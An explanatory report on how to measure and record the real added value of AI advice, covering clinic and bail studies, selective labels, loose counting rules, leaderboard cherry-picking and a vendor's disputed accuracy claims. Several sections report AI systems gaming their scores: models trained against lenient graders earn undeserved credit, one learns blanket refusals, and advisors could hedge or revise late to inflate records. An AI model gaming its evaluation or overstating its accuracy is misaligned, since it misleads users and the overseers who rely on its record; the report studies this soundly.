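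Patients whom a rule can't assign to a doctor may differ from the rest. *Unattributed Medicare beneficiaries have greater social disadvantage* found that one set of rules assigned 91% of 39 million patients. Of the unassigned patients, 10.5% were Black, compared with 6.5% of those assigned. A score based only on assigned patients would give too little weight to some groups.

When a user consults an AI assistant, an engineer and a friend about one dishwasher, it is hard to decide how much credit the assistant should get for the decision. Crediting whoever the user consulted most would favour an assistant that asks many questions, while crediting the last source consulted would usually favour the engineer.

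Asking the user who deserves the credit may not help. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 people played a naval battle game with two AI advisors, one for attack and one for defence. Players made a decision every minute and received a final score after up to seven minutes. After a bad game, they often failed to identify the decisions that had caused it and tended to blame one of the advisors. The changes they made had little to do with what had gone wrong. The sample is small, but many users of AI advice also rely on several sources and learn the result late.

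### Before and after advice in two Nigerian clinics

A more direct way to measure added value is to record, before the advice arrives, what the user would do without it. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) did this at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, and reported the results in the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*

The study covered 660 visits between January and May 2025. Each patient first saw one of 21 community health workers, who have a three-year diploma. The health worker wrote a care plan with a diagnosis, tests and prescriptions. A language model then commented on the plan, and the health worker wrote a second version. Neither version affected the patient's care. An on-site physician examined the patient independently, decided on the treatment, and later compared the two plans without knowing which came after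 the AI's feedback.

Because each patient has two plans by the same health worker, differences between patients or health workers can't explain a difference between the plans. But no group of health workers revised their plans without AI feedback, so some of any improvement could come from taking a second look.

In response to the feedback, the health workers changed the prescriptions in 54% of plans, the diagnosis in 41% and the tests in 33%. They said the AI had helped them provide better care for 95% of patients.

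The researchers used another model, GPT-5, to sort the AI's suggestions by whether they would bring the plan closer to the physician's. The AI suggested an average of 3.75 changes per patient, and health workers adopted 34% of them.

| Effect of the suggestion | Suggestions per patient | Adopted per patient | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer to the physician's plan | 1.98 | 0.74 | 37% |
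| Further from the physician's plan | 1.32 | 0.44 | 34% |
| Unclear | 0.45 | 0.09 | 19% |

The health workers adopted harmful-looking suggestions nearly as often as helpful ones, so they did almost nothing to filter out bad advice. On average, their revisions contained only 0.3 more steps towards the physician's plan than away from it. The physician's plan isn't always right, but physicians have much more training than the health workers.

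For the physicians' own ratings, Abaluck and colleagues used only the last 491 visits, because in earlier visits a software error had always shown physicians the original plan before the revised one. The physicians found an error in 64% of the plans written without the AI. The share was 0.9 percentage points lower for the revised plans, a difference that was not statistically significant. Missing medicines became less common, falling by 2.5 points from 38%, while useless tests rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients.

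Three academic doctors also reviewed the plans for 59 patients without seeing the patients. Two of the three reviewed each patient's plans. The researchers chose these cases because the on-site physician had rated the first plan as very harmful or seen a large difference between the two plans.

| Plans for the same 59 patients | Academic doctors, from the notes | Physicians who examined the patients |
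|---|---|---|
| First plan contained an error | 63% | 93% |
| Change after AI feedback | −16 points | −4 points |
| First plan risked long-term harm | 20% | 47% |
| Change after AI feedback | −8 points | −7 points |

Only the academic doctors' changes were statistically significant. With 59 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the on-site physicians' 4-point improvement runs from 13 points better to 6 points worse, so chance may explain part of the gap between the two groups. But the academic doctors also clearly preferred the revised plans when judging which plan was less harmful, and the on-site physicians did not.

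Much of the disagreement seems to concern patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the AI prompted extra treatment. The academic doctors may have understood the long-term risks better, while the physicians who met the patients may have known that the treatment was unlikely to work or had little to do with why they came. We can't tell from the study which group was right, and a record based on only one group's judgments would present that group's opinion as the AI's added value.

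Laboratory tests gave some evidence independent of either group's opinion. The AI's feedback led health workers to add 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary tract infections, and only one of each was positive. When the researchers offered the anaemia test to every eligible patient with suitable symptoms, about 11% of results were positive, so the AI was probably not picking out the right patients. The feedback also led health workers to skip 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. It had no significant effect on whether patients with these three conditions would have received the right treatment.

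The one missed malaria case shows why even a before-and-after comparison can't always show who is responsible. The AI had told the health worker to confirm a positive malaria test before starting treatment. The health worker instead deleted the test and left the malaria drug in the plan. The advice was right as written, but its measured added value in that case was negative. The failure belongs in the product's record but not in the advice's, as with the Kenyan alerts that may never have reached the officer.

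What users tell the AI also affects its advice. The researchers reran the feedback using the physician's description of each patient instead of the health worker's. The suggestions about tests improved, but the AI still made more than one suggestion per patient that led away from the physician's plan, so poor notes were only part of the problem.

### Withholding the advice at random

Another way to measure added value is to show the advice in randomly chosen cases and withhold it in the rest. The AI Consult trial in Kenya did this with clinicians. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used the same approach for bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge either releases an arrested person on a promise to return or demands cash bail. A formula based on age and criminal history recommended one or the other, and the judge saw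 the recommendation only in randomly chosen cases.

The judges' decisions matched the formula's recommendation in about 70% of cases when they didn't see it and about 75% when they did. Their error rate was no lower when they saw it. The formula alone would have done worse than the judges, mainly because it would have required cash bail from too many people who would have behaved well without bail.

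Those findings are surprising at first, because nobody knows how often the judges were wrong. If a judge demands cash bail, nobody learns how the person would have behaved if released without it. This is the *selective labels* problem, in which a decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome needed to evaluate that decision. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same problem at a small-loans company where D'Amour worked. The company knew whether approved borrowers repaid, but it had no repayment data for the applicants its loan officers had turned away.

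Random assignment makes it possible to measure the difference between two error rates without knowing either one. Suppose a lender randomly splits 1,000 applicants into two groups of 500.

| | Officers alone | Officers with AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 270 | 295 |
| Approved and defaulted | 30 | 25 |
| Turned away | 200 | 180 |

The officers with advice approved 5 fewer people who defaulted and 25 more who repaid. Nobody knows how many reliable borrowers either group turned away, but random assignment gave both groups about the same number of reliable borrowers, so the officers with advice turned away about 25 fewer. The advice therefore prevented about 30 mistakes in 500 cases, an added value of about 6 percentage points if both kinds of mistake count equally.

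The method assumes that only the decision affects the outcome. If borrowers repay more conscientiously because they know an AI approved them, the comparison is invalid. The method also assumes that advice in one case doesn't affect decisions in later ones. That is doubtful for assistants that teach their users something, which is why the Kenyan researchers randomised clinicians instead of patients.

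Random assignment can put limits on the AI's stand-alone success rate but doesn't determine it exactly. The outcome is known when the officers approved a loan that the AI would have refused, but not when they refused a loan that the AI would have approved. If the unknown cases make up 10% of applicants, the AI could be right and the officers wrong in all of them, or the reverse, so the difference between their error rates is uncertain over a range of 20 percentage points.

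Such a range can still show which decision-maker is better. In the bail study, judges who had not seen the formula's recommendation released 20.7% of people against its advice and demanded cash bail from another 9.4% whom it would have released. If at least 73% of those released against its advice behaved well, the formula would make more mistakes than the judges overall, even if it was right about everyone in the other group.

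### Outcomes that a decision hides

Medical researchers have known a version of this problem for decades as *verification bias*. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that it arises when only patients selected for a definitive test find out whether they have a disease. Suppose an AI tells 80 of 100 patients that they need no test, and 4 of those 80 are ill. If their doctors follow the advice and the illness goes undetected until much later, the AI will appear to have missed nobody.

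Record-keepers can try to fill in missing outcomes using similar cases, but they can adjust only for differences they recorded. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) stresses that the problem gets worse when the person deciding knows things the record doesn't contain. For example, if a loan officer rejects someone for giving evasive answers and doesn't record the reason, an approved applicant with the same income and debts is a poor guide to whether the rejected one would have repaid.

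Sometimes the decision also causes the outcome that seems to confirm the forecast. After a cardiac arrest, a forecast that a comatose patient won't recover may lead doctors to withdraw life support. If the patient then dies, a careless record-keeper will count the forecast as correct. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,497 patients who were comatose after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them (57%), nobody can know whether they would have recovered with continued treatment, because doctors limited it or another fatal problem came first.

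For each of those patients, three to five experts had estimated the chance of recovery if treatment had continued. Shen and colleagues used these estimates in place of the missing outcomes and scored prediction models separately on the two groups of patients. Models that were similarly good at ranking the patients with known outcomes could give very different probabilities for the others. Training the researchers' own model to agree with the experts generally made it less accurate on the known outcomes.

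The separate scores also work well for a record of advice, as long as nobody mistakes expert opinion for fact. The experts may share the pessimism of the doctors who withdrew treatment, and an AI with the same bias would then score well against both.

### Judging from the log alone

Most AI advice involves no experiment, so the record-keeper can log what the advisor recommended, what the user did and how it turned out, but not how the rejected option would have turned out. Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, asks whether such a log is still enough to tell whether the advisor or the user is better informed. He counts one party as better informed if it knows everything the other does and something extra that leads to better choices.

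The answer is no if both simply say or do what they think best. In one of Babichenko's examples, a safe option is always worth 2 points, while a risky one is worth 3 if it works and 1 if it doesn't, so the risky option is better if its chance of working is above 50%. The log contains three kinds of case in equal numbers.

| User's choice | Advice | Risky option's chance if the advisor knows more | Risky option's chance if the user knows more |
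|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 0% | 40% |
| Safe | Risky | 80% | 40% |
| Risky | Risky | 80% | 80% |

The last two columns describe two worlds that produce the same log, because the user tries the risky option only in the third kind of case. However much data of this kind we collect, we can't tell which world the record comes from. Following the advice in the disputed cases would have raised the average result from 2 points to 2.6 in the first world and lowered it to 1.8 in the second.

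Babichenko then supposes both parties know about the test and care only about winning it. He mainly considers *scoring tests*, which give each case a number based on the recommendation, the choice and the outcome, and pick a winner from the average. Identification becomes possible if the user and the advisor choose at the same time. When there are two options, the user gains the value of the outcome if their choices match and loses it if they differ. The user wins if the average is zero or more.

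Suppose one option is worth 9 points and the other 1. A user who knows this can choose the better option 10% of the time and the worse one 90% of the time. Matches and mismatches then cancel out (0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1), so the average is zero whatever the advisor does, and the user wins. A user who wrongly thinks both options are worth 5 will choose each half the time. An advisor who knows the true values can always name the worse option. The user then averages 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 9 = −4, and the advisor wins.

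This test identifies the better-informed party, but it leads the well-informed user to take the better option only one time in ten and average 1.8 points instead of 9. With two options, tossing a coin guarantees half of the value that good decisions would bring. Babichenko proves that when choices are simultaneous, no scoring test can guarantee more than that and also identify the better-informed party.

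If one party sees the other's choice before making its own, no scoring test works in general. The second party can learn from the first one's choice and keep its own score steady without knowing anything else. This matters for AI because advice and decisions normally come one after the other.

As an exception, identification is possible if the advisor goes first and the user is choosing between a risky option and a safe one of known value, such as paying for a repair or buying a new machine with a warranty. If the user chooses the safe option, the case scores zero. If the user takes the risk, the advisor is scored on the difference between the result of its recommendation and the result of the other option. A better-informed user can expose bad advice by taking the risk whenever the advice is wrong.

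The exception does not apply when the user decides first and then asks the assistant to comment. An advisor who knows that the user was wrong to choose the safe option cannot prove it, because nobody will see how the risky option would have turned out.

Even the workable test gives the user some bad incentives. If the advisor recommends a repair with only a 40% chance of working, a user who wants to win should pay for it, because its likely failure will count against the advisor. If the repair has an 80% chance, the same user should refuse it, because success would count in the advisor's favor.

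Ordinary users have no reason to play such games against their assistant, so Babichenko's assumption about motives is extreme for AI advice. His first example is more troubling for a record-keeper because it involves no gaming. He also shows that when choices are simultaneous, more complicated tests can avoid most of the loss. These tests check the two parties in only a small and shrinking share of cases and reward good results in the rest.

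A simpler solution is to collect forecasts as well as choices. Babichenko suggests asking the user and the AI to forecast the outcome of the option the user takes, then comparing their average squared errors. In the long run, the better-informed party will have the lower error, and a small reward for good results gives the user a reason to keep choosing well. Comparing forecasts for the same option also limits how much the AI can gain by steering the user, which is the problem that decision scoring rules try to solve.

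A log can record three forecasts for each case: the user's before the advice, the AI's, and the user's after the advice.

A user might give a repair a 50% chance of lasting a year, hear 80% from the AI and settle on 70%. If the repair lasts, the Brier scores are 0.25 for the user's initial forecast, 0.04 for the AI's and 0.09 for the user's final forecast, so the advice improved the user's score by 0.16. Averaged over many repairs, these scores would separate the AI's forecasting skill from the user's, but only for repairs that users chose to pay for.

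## How loose counting rules make an AI look more reliable

Suppose an assistant has given 100 pieces of advice and every outcome that can be known is in.

| Kind of advice | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 40 | Right in 28 |
| List of options | 20 | First option right in 8, any option right in 14 |
| Conditional | 20 | Condition met in 10, advice right in 6 of those |
| Revised | 20 | First version right in 8, last version right in 15 |

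A strict record-keeper scores only the first option on a list and the first version of revised advice, and excludes the ten cases whose condition was not met. The assistant is then right in 28 + 8 + 6 + 8 = 50 of the remaining 90 cases. The next table shows the effect of relaxing the rules one at a time, keeping each earlier change.

| Change to the rules | Right | Scored | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
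| None (strict count) | 50 | 90 | 56% |
| Any listed option counts | 56 | 90 | 62% |
| Advice counts as right if its condition was not met | 66 | 100 | 66% |
| The last version counts | 73 | 100 | 73% |
| Drop the 12 failures where the user departed from the advice | 73 | 88 | 83% |

The advice is the same in every row, but the failure rate falls from 44% to 17%. Chance can't explain a 27-point drop, since the 95% margin of error on the strict count is about 10 points either way. If only a rival's developer kept to the strict rules, a rival that was right in 63 of 90 cases (70%) would look worse than this assistant.

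Each change alone adds between 4 and 9 points to the strict rate, which might not seem outrageous. Readers couldn't detect the changes from coverage either. It falls only from 90% under the strict rules to 88% under the loosest ones, because the loosest rules add ten void cases as successes and exclude 12 failures.

Counts other than the strict one can be fair. If every user acted after the assistant's last reply, it is fair to score the last version, and that change alone gives 57 of 90, or 63%. The last row of the table is much harder to defend, because it removes failures and keeps successes. Suppose users departed from the advice in 40 cases, of which 28 count as right. Leaving out all 40 would give 45 of 60, or 75%, so most of the rise from 73% to 83% comes from removing only the failures.

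A record can rise from 56% to 83% because a vendor picks the counting rules after seeing the results, because a record-keeper decides doubtful cases in the AI's favor, or because an AI trained or selected on the score learns to word its advice in ways that raise that score.

### Publishing the best of several

Four yes-or-no choices produce 16 possible success rates for the log. A vendor could calculate all 16 and publish the highest without falsifying a single entry. No study seems to have directly measured how often AI vendors do this with records of advice. The closest evidence concerns developers who test several models and publish the best score.

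*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote between two anonymous answers and the votes determine each model's score. Some developers privately tested many unreleased variants and could choose which one to release. Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models. To see how much this could help, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

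LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two copies' margins of error overlap. They do, and chance alone can easily produce a 17-point gap when each score has a margin of about 21 points. But a developer who publishes only the higher score tends to overstate the model's performance. With margins this wide, the best score among 27 identical copies would be about 20 points too high on average.

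The two sides disagree about the size of the effect. LMArena estimates it at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to fade as new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues' simulation gives larger but inconsistent figures, with a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in a summary box and about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. LMArena says these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ.

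*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note defending the leaderboard, adds that some variants really are better and that a benchmark should help developers find them. This is a fair point, but the best variant's score also reflects luck. Suppose a developer tests ten versions of an assistant on 100 cases each. If all ten have a true success rate of 60%, the best will score about 67.5% on average. If their true rates vary around 60% with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best will score about 69% on average, but its true rate will be about 62%. By advertising that score, the developer would claim a 9-point improvement over the average version when the real improvement is about 2 points.

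Testing an AI on new cases separates merit from luck, because only merit carries over. LMArena promised to label a model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release, if more than ten models had been in testing at once.

Testing on new cases helps less when the choice of counting rule has raised the score. The loosest rules would raise it again on the next 100 pieces of advice, so the score might stay at 83% year after year.

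### The Pieces settlement

A vendor can also choose which errors to count. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells AI that summarises patients' conditions for hospital staff. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which are the same number. (A hallucination is a false statement that an AI makes up.) In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General's office announced a settlement with the company after an investigation found its accuracy figures "likely inaccurate". At least four large Texas hospitals were using the product.

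The rate of severe errors depends on how "severe" is defined. Imagine 100,000 summaries, of which 2,000 contain an invented statement, 50 contain one that could change a patient's treatment, and one contains one that could kill. The rate could accurately be reported as 2%, 0.05% or 0.001%.

The measured error rate also depends on how the company looks for errors. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that Pieces picks summaries at random, has a second AI flag any that may contain a severe hallucination, and sends those to a physician. This can cause verification bias. If the second AI misses half of the severe errors, the measured rate will be half the true rate. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, a company would also need to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error.

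Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rate. It said that the industry had no standard for classifying the risk of hallucinations and that its own system had taken years to build. There are good reasons to want such a standard. Doshi (2026) argues in *Beyond Accuracy* that the usual measures treat all errors in medical answers as equally serious, and proposes giving attention to risky language such as treatment instructions and statements about urgency. A hospital would rather know about the 50 errors that could change treatment than about 2,000 errors of every kind.

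According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), Pieces must for five years state what any advertised metric means and how it is calculated, unless an independent auditor's findings support the claim. The settlement didn't fine the company or forbid it to use its own measure. The case is good evidence that a rate can mislead buyers who don't know its definition. It is no evidence that anyone picked the definition after seeing the results, because the dispute was about whether the figures were accurate, not when the company settled on its definitions.

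### Good records without skill

Counting all errors equally can also make an advisor look more reliable than it is, if its failures are rare and very large. In *The Hedge Fund Game*, Foster and Young (2007) describe a fictional fund manager, Oz, who has no skill and manages $100 million of investors' money. Oz sells contracts for $100,000 each, and each one pays the buyer $1 million if an event with a 10% chance happens within the year. Oz puts all the money into government bills that yield 4%, which is enough to back 111 contracts.

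Each year there is a 90% chance that the event doesn't happen and the fund earns about 15.5%, and a 10% chance that it does happen and the investors lose nearly everything. The chance of five good years in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%, and Oz can expect over $19 million in fees during that time.

The trick works for any record. Foster and Young prove that an unskilled manager can imitate any series of returns above the benchmark, with a probability of

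1 ÷ (*x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*ₜ)

where each *x* is the factor by which the fund beats the benchmark in one year. For Oz, *x* is 1.11, and five such years give the same 59%. A more spectacular record is harder to fake, but a decent one is easy.

An AI advisor could build a perfect record while giving advice that occasionally leads to disaster. Suppose it always tells people that a faint smell near the boiler is nothing to worry about, and this is right 99 times in 100. The advisor has a 61% chance of getting 50 cases in a row right, but the one failure in 100 may be a gas explosion. Every entry in that perfect record would be accurate, but the record would not yet include an explosion.

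A longer record is better evidence of skill, but the evidence builds slowly. By Foster and Young's formula, a manager without skill has a 5% chance of beating the benchmark by a factor of 20, so a record that good would be fairly convincing. At Oz's pace, beating the benchmark by that much would take 29 years. *A strategy-proof test of portfolio returns* develops a test that allows for losses that haven't happened yet, and describes it as conservative.

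*Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers*, the later, published version of the argument, concludes that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers on their returns alone. Delaying bonuses or clawing them back doesn't solve the problem unless investors can also see what the manager is doing. It is easier to see what an AI advisor is doing than what a hedge fund is doing, because anyone who reads 50 of the advisor's replies about gas smells can see the risk in them before the first accident.

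### Reading doubtful cases kindly

A vendor may set good rules in advance and still get an inflated score if graders give the advisor the benefit of the doubt. Researchers' rules for graders vary widely in how much leniency they allow.

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) used an AI grader with instructions to mark an answer correct if any part of it matched the right answer, unless the answer directly contradicted it. The rule had a legitimate purpose, since chatbots often bury the right answer in a long reply. For questions with several right answers, *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) required every item the model gave to be correct. Under that rule, which is stricter than even the "strict" count, a list of a blocked filter, a failed pump and a kinked hose is wrong when only the pump has failed. If all 20 lists in the log named rival options,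 none would count as right, and the success rate would be 42 of 90, or 47%.

The study of warm models checked its grader against two of its authors, who used the same lenient criteria and agreed with the grader on 90% and 86% of a sample. High agreement shows that people can apply a rule consistently, which they could also do with a bad rule.

The tone of the instructions can matter as much as the rule. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), an AI model marked 1,038 exam answers several times under different instructions. In a "lenient" role, its marks averaged 15 points too high. Under two sets of strict instructions, they were about 5 and 18 points too low. In a "rigorous" role, they were still nearly 7 points too high, so a role's name doesn't reliably show how strictly the model will mark.

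Earlier conversations may make an AI grader more lenient even if nobody asks it to be. *The Memory Trap* (2026) tested AI agents that keep notes from earlier conversations and use them later. Notes about empathy led both Claude Opus models in the test to give higher grades to flawed mathematical proofs, and notes about rigour led all five models to give lower grades to strong ones.

Lenient grading isn't always a mistake, though. In *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment* (2025), teachers gave programming assignments a higher average grade than any of 18 AI models did. The study suggests that teachers may consider a student's intent and partial understanding. Someone grading advice might likewise know that the user took "have a look at the pump" as a recommendation to replace it.

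A clear standard removes much of the room for interpretation. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026), several models graded each other's answers to 24 open-ended exam questions. The answer accounted for 95.6% of the variation in scores, and the choice of grader for 0.2%. Removing the detailed criteria but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference. Unlike exam questions, however, advice to repair a dishwasher usually has no official answer. The hard part of grading advice is deciding what it committed the advisor to, as the amber labels in the Watson study showed.

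All of this evidence comes from exams, proofs and factual questions. No one seems to have run a direct test, which would mean giving the same log of advice to record-keepers who have a stake in the score and to others who don't.

### Systems that learn what the score rewards

So far, only the counting has varied. If developers use a score to train an AI or to choose between versions of it, the advice changes too.

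Choosing which version of an AI to keep can be enough to make it look more reliable, as happened when a developer kept the version of an assistant with the lower Brier score. Suppose version A names one option and is right 60% of the time. Version B names three, with the first right 50% of the time and at least one right 75% of the time. A developer who counts an answer as right if any option in it is correct will keep B, even though A's recommendation is right more often than B's first one.

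Training can have a similar effect. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and science questions. An AI grader checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the training rewarded answers that met more of them. The researchers used either a weak grader or a stronger one, and a panel of three leading models judged the results separately.

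Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the share of the grader's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The model's score from the weak grader kept climbing, while its score from the panel levelled off. With the stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't trend upwards.

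The undeserved credits resemble the generous readings a human record-keeper might make. In 36% of them, the answer met only part of a criterion. In 35%, the grader gave credit for something the answer hadn't stated, and in 29% it accepted a loose match. The grader was this lenient even though it had been instructed to credit a criterion only if the answer met every part. It had seemed reasonable at the start, when it agreed with the panel on about 83% of criteria for the untrained model's medical answers and wrongly gave credit on about 10%.

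Better grading solved only part of the problem. After medical training with the stronger grader, judges that used the criteria preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions, but judges that ignored the criteria preferred the original model's on 78.4%. About 90% of the criteria's weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and very little penalised errors. The trained model's answers became more complete, less accurate and much wordier. The researchers ran each configuration only once and used only AI judges, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

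*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) avoids the second weakness. Its models had to explain decisions made under written policies, and software could calculate the correct score exactly. In every repeat of the experiment, training against one over-generous checker produced a lower true score than training on the exact score, and the difference was statistically significant in most repeats. A different over-generous checker lowered the true score even more. The experiments used small models and a narrow task.

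Models can also learn when not to answer. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". One AI judge wrongly rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states. The model trained with that judge then refused 98% of new questions of that type, but got 94% of them right when the researchers blocked "I don't know" as a reply. The overall accuracy and refusal rates didn't show this loss.

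The result shows that a few verdicts can teach a model to avoid a subject, though it isn't an example of inflation, because that judge was too harsh. When the researchers changed only those 12 verdicts by hand, refusals went from 5% to 90%. When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, however, the model memorised it for that question alone. Habits about whether to answer spread to new cases far more readily than individual mistakes did, which is worrying for any scoring rule that rewards a model for avoiding commitment.

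The evidence on hedging is more mixed. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trained a model to describe images, treats phrases such as "possibly" and "A or B" as a common way to game a score. Its formula allows a few such phrases, depending on the length of the description, and then cuts the reward for each extra one. The experiment didn't test how much the model would have hedged without the penalty. However, training on a single overall score led the model to write much shorter descriptions, which contained fewer false claims but left out more facts.

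What an AI learns depends on what its scoring rule rewards, and a rule that leaves hedged advice out of the track record rewards hedging. Other scoring methods penalize it. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), AI models scored confident and hedged versions of job candidates' answers. All seven models in one comparison gave the hedged versions lower average scores, by between 0.41 and 1.30 points. A system trained on those scores would presumably learn to sound confident even when it was unsure.

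Voiding hedged answers can raise an AI's success rate even when the hedging is honest. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models' hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and their unhedged ones 40.2%. A record-keeper who voided the hedged answers would raise the success rate from about 56% to 60%. Three-quarters of the wrong answers were unhedged, so these models were hardly hedging to protect their scores.

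Developers can also have honest reasons to build a model that lists answers. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trained models to give several possible answers, ideally with a confidence for each, because many real questions have no single certain answer. The method worked on medical diagnosis and coding, among other tasks. Such a model would score very well if a correct answer anywhere in its list counted as a success, even though its developers had done nothing wrong.

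If advice isn't counted when its conditions go unmet, an advisor can raise its score by attaching unlikely conditions. If only the last version counts, it can do so by revising late. Nobody appears to have tested whether an advisor trained under either rule learns to do this. It would be surprising if a capable system never did, but that is an inference from the scoring arithmetic and from the experiments above, in which models learned other ways to raise their scores.

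### Telling inflation from ordinary ambiguity

Most lenient rules were written for a good reason, such as being fair to long answers or to an advisor that corrected itself. Accidents can also change a record, as clerical errors did in the I/B/E/S database. A high score under loose rules is therefore weak evidence that anyone meant to deceive.

The date of each rule is better evidence than how lenient it sounds. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) accepts "Correct Vagueness" in its grading, but its authors developed the conditions on 50 samples and tested them on 50 others, so they couldn't have adjusted the rules to suit the test results. If a vendor's rule on lists first appears after the outcomes, the vendor should explain why.

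In the log, 35 cases changed status, and every change helped the assistant. Because counting any listed option can never hurt the assistant, those cases reflect only four decisions, all in the vendor's favour. If each decision had been a toss-up, that would happen one time in 16. This is suggestive at most, and one generous record-keeper could easily have made all four decisions in good faith. With ten such decisions, the chance would be about one in 1,000, and a record-keeper acting in good faith would at least need a strong habit of generosity.

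An honest counting rule should also apply when it hurts the advisor's record. A record-keeper who believes that the advisor isn't responsible when users depart from its advice should exclude the successes in those cases as well as the failures, and apply the same rule to rival advisors. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) excludes multiple-choice answers that neither its software nor a backup AI grader can interpret, rather than counting them as wrong. This can only help a model's score. But the benchmark applies the rule to every model and publishes the number of unscored answers beside the accuracy, which suggests that the rule isn't meant to hide failures.

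Repeated grading needs a similar check. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), AI graders scored the same work three times, and the highest and lowest scores differed by 6 points on average. About half of the score changes after a revision were no bigger than the grader's inconsistency. A vendor who had everything graded three times and kept the highest score would gain roughly 3 points. An outsider can detect this by having the work graded again, since scores that weren't picked this way should rise about as often as they fall.

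When and where an AI hedges can help show whether it has learned to game its score. Mahmoud and colleagues could see the problem because the training grader's scores and the panel's scores diverged as training went on. The same comparison would work for an advisor. If lists and conditions become more common in its answers from version to version, but the share of users who get a good result stays flat, the score is probably driving the change.

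Evaluators can also test conditions one at a time. A useful condition separates cases where the advice works from cases where it doesn't. Some users go ahead even though the condition has failed, like the one who paid £160 for a repair, and their results show whether the condition mattered. If advice succeeds 80% of the time when its condition holds and 40% when users go ahead without it, the condition probably helps predict when the advice will work. If both rates are 50%, the condition only removed doubtful advice from the record.

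None of these checks can establish what anyone intended, and for many purposes they don't have to. Foster and Young distinguish a con artist, who knows he has no skill, from an unskilled manager who sincerely believes he has some. With the usual fees, the same risky strategy pays best for both, and their investors do equally badly. Intent matters to a regulator deciding on a penalty, but the 83% misleads a user choosing an assistant whether or not anyone meant it to.

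## Keeping a record that is hard to inflate

The 100-case log could yield 56% or 83% because the record-keeper could still choose the counting rules after the outcomes were known. Publishing dated rules before the advisor gives any advice removes that choice. If a rule changes, the new version applies only to advice given after the change, as with GIPS composites.

Some rules depend on facts nobody knows yet, such as how much the results will vary. Mahale (2026) faced this problem in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* when planning an experiment on AI systems that reach a decision in several steps, and fixed a procedure for calculating the number of cases instead of the number itself. A record-keeper could likewise promise to publish a success rate for each subject as soon as its margin of error falls below 5 points, so that nobody could stop counting on a day when the score happened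 to look good.

### Turning a reply into an entry

The next step is to convert each reply into fixed fields on the day the advisor gives it. Della Penna (2026) calls this *hardening* in *Beyond Self-Resolution* and requires that replies with the same meaning produce the same entry. An easy test is to reword a hundred logged replies and count how many entries change.

For the dishwasher conversation, with invented dates and version numbers, the entry might look like this.

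| Field | First reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March 2025, 10:02 | 3 March 2025, 10:05 |
| Version of the AI | Model 4.1, system prompt 12, phone app, no web search | The same |
| Exact words | Stored in full | Stored in full |
| Action | Repair or refurbished replacement, no first choice | Replacement |
| Condition | For the repair, a quote below £150 | None |
| Probability | 70% that a repaired machine runs for a year | None new, and the 70% still stands |
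| Expiry | Lapses if the user hasn't acted by 2 April 2025 | The same |
| Reason for the change | | User mentioned a friend's failed repair, but no new fact about this machine |

The assistant never said how long its advice was valid, so the expiry date comes from a 30-day default in the rules. The record-keeper adds three more lines as the facts become known.

| Added later | Date | Entry | Evidence |
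|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | 10 March 2025 | Not met, at £160 | Engineer's written quote |
| Uptake | 12 March 2025 | User paid for the repair, against the second reply | User's answer to a short survey |
| Outcome | 12 March 2026 | Machine still works | User's video, judged by someone who had not seen the advice |

The entry contains no verdict, but a reader can use it to work out all four verdicts this conversation can receive and the Brier score of 0.09 for the 70% forecast.

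An AI can fill in the fields, but Della Penna warns that this tidying can discard useful nuance, which is another reason to keep the exact words. It would help if the assistant ended its reply with the same fields in plain language, so that the user could correct any misunderstanding at once and the entry would match something the user had read.

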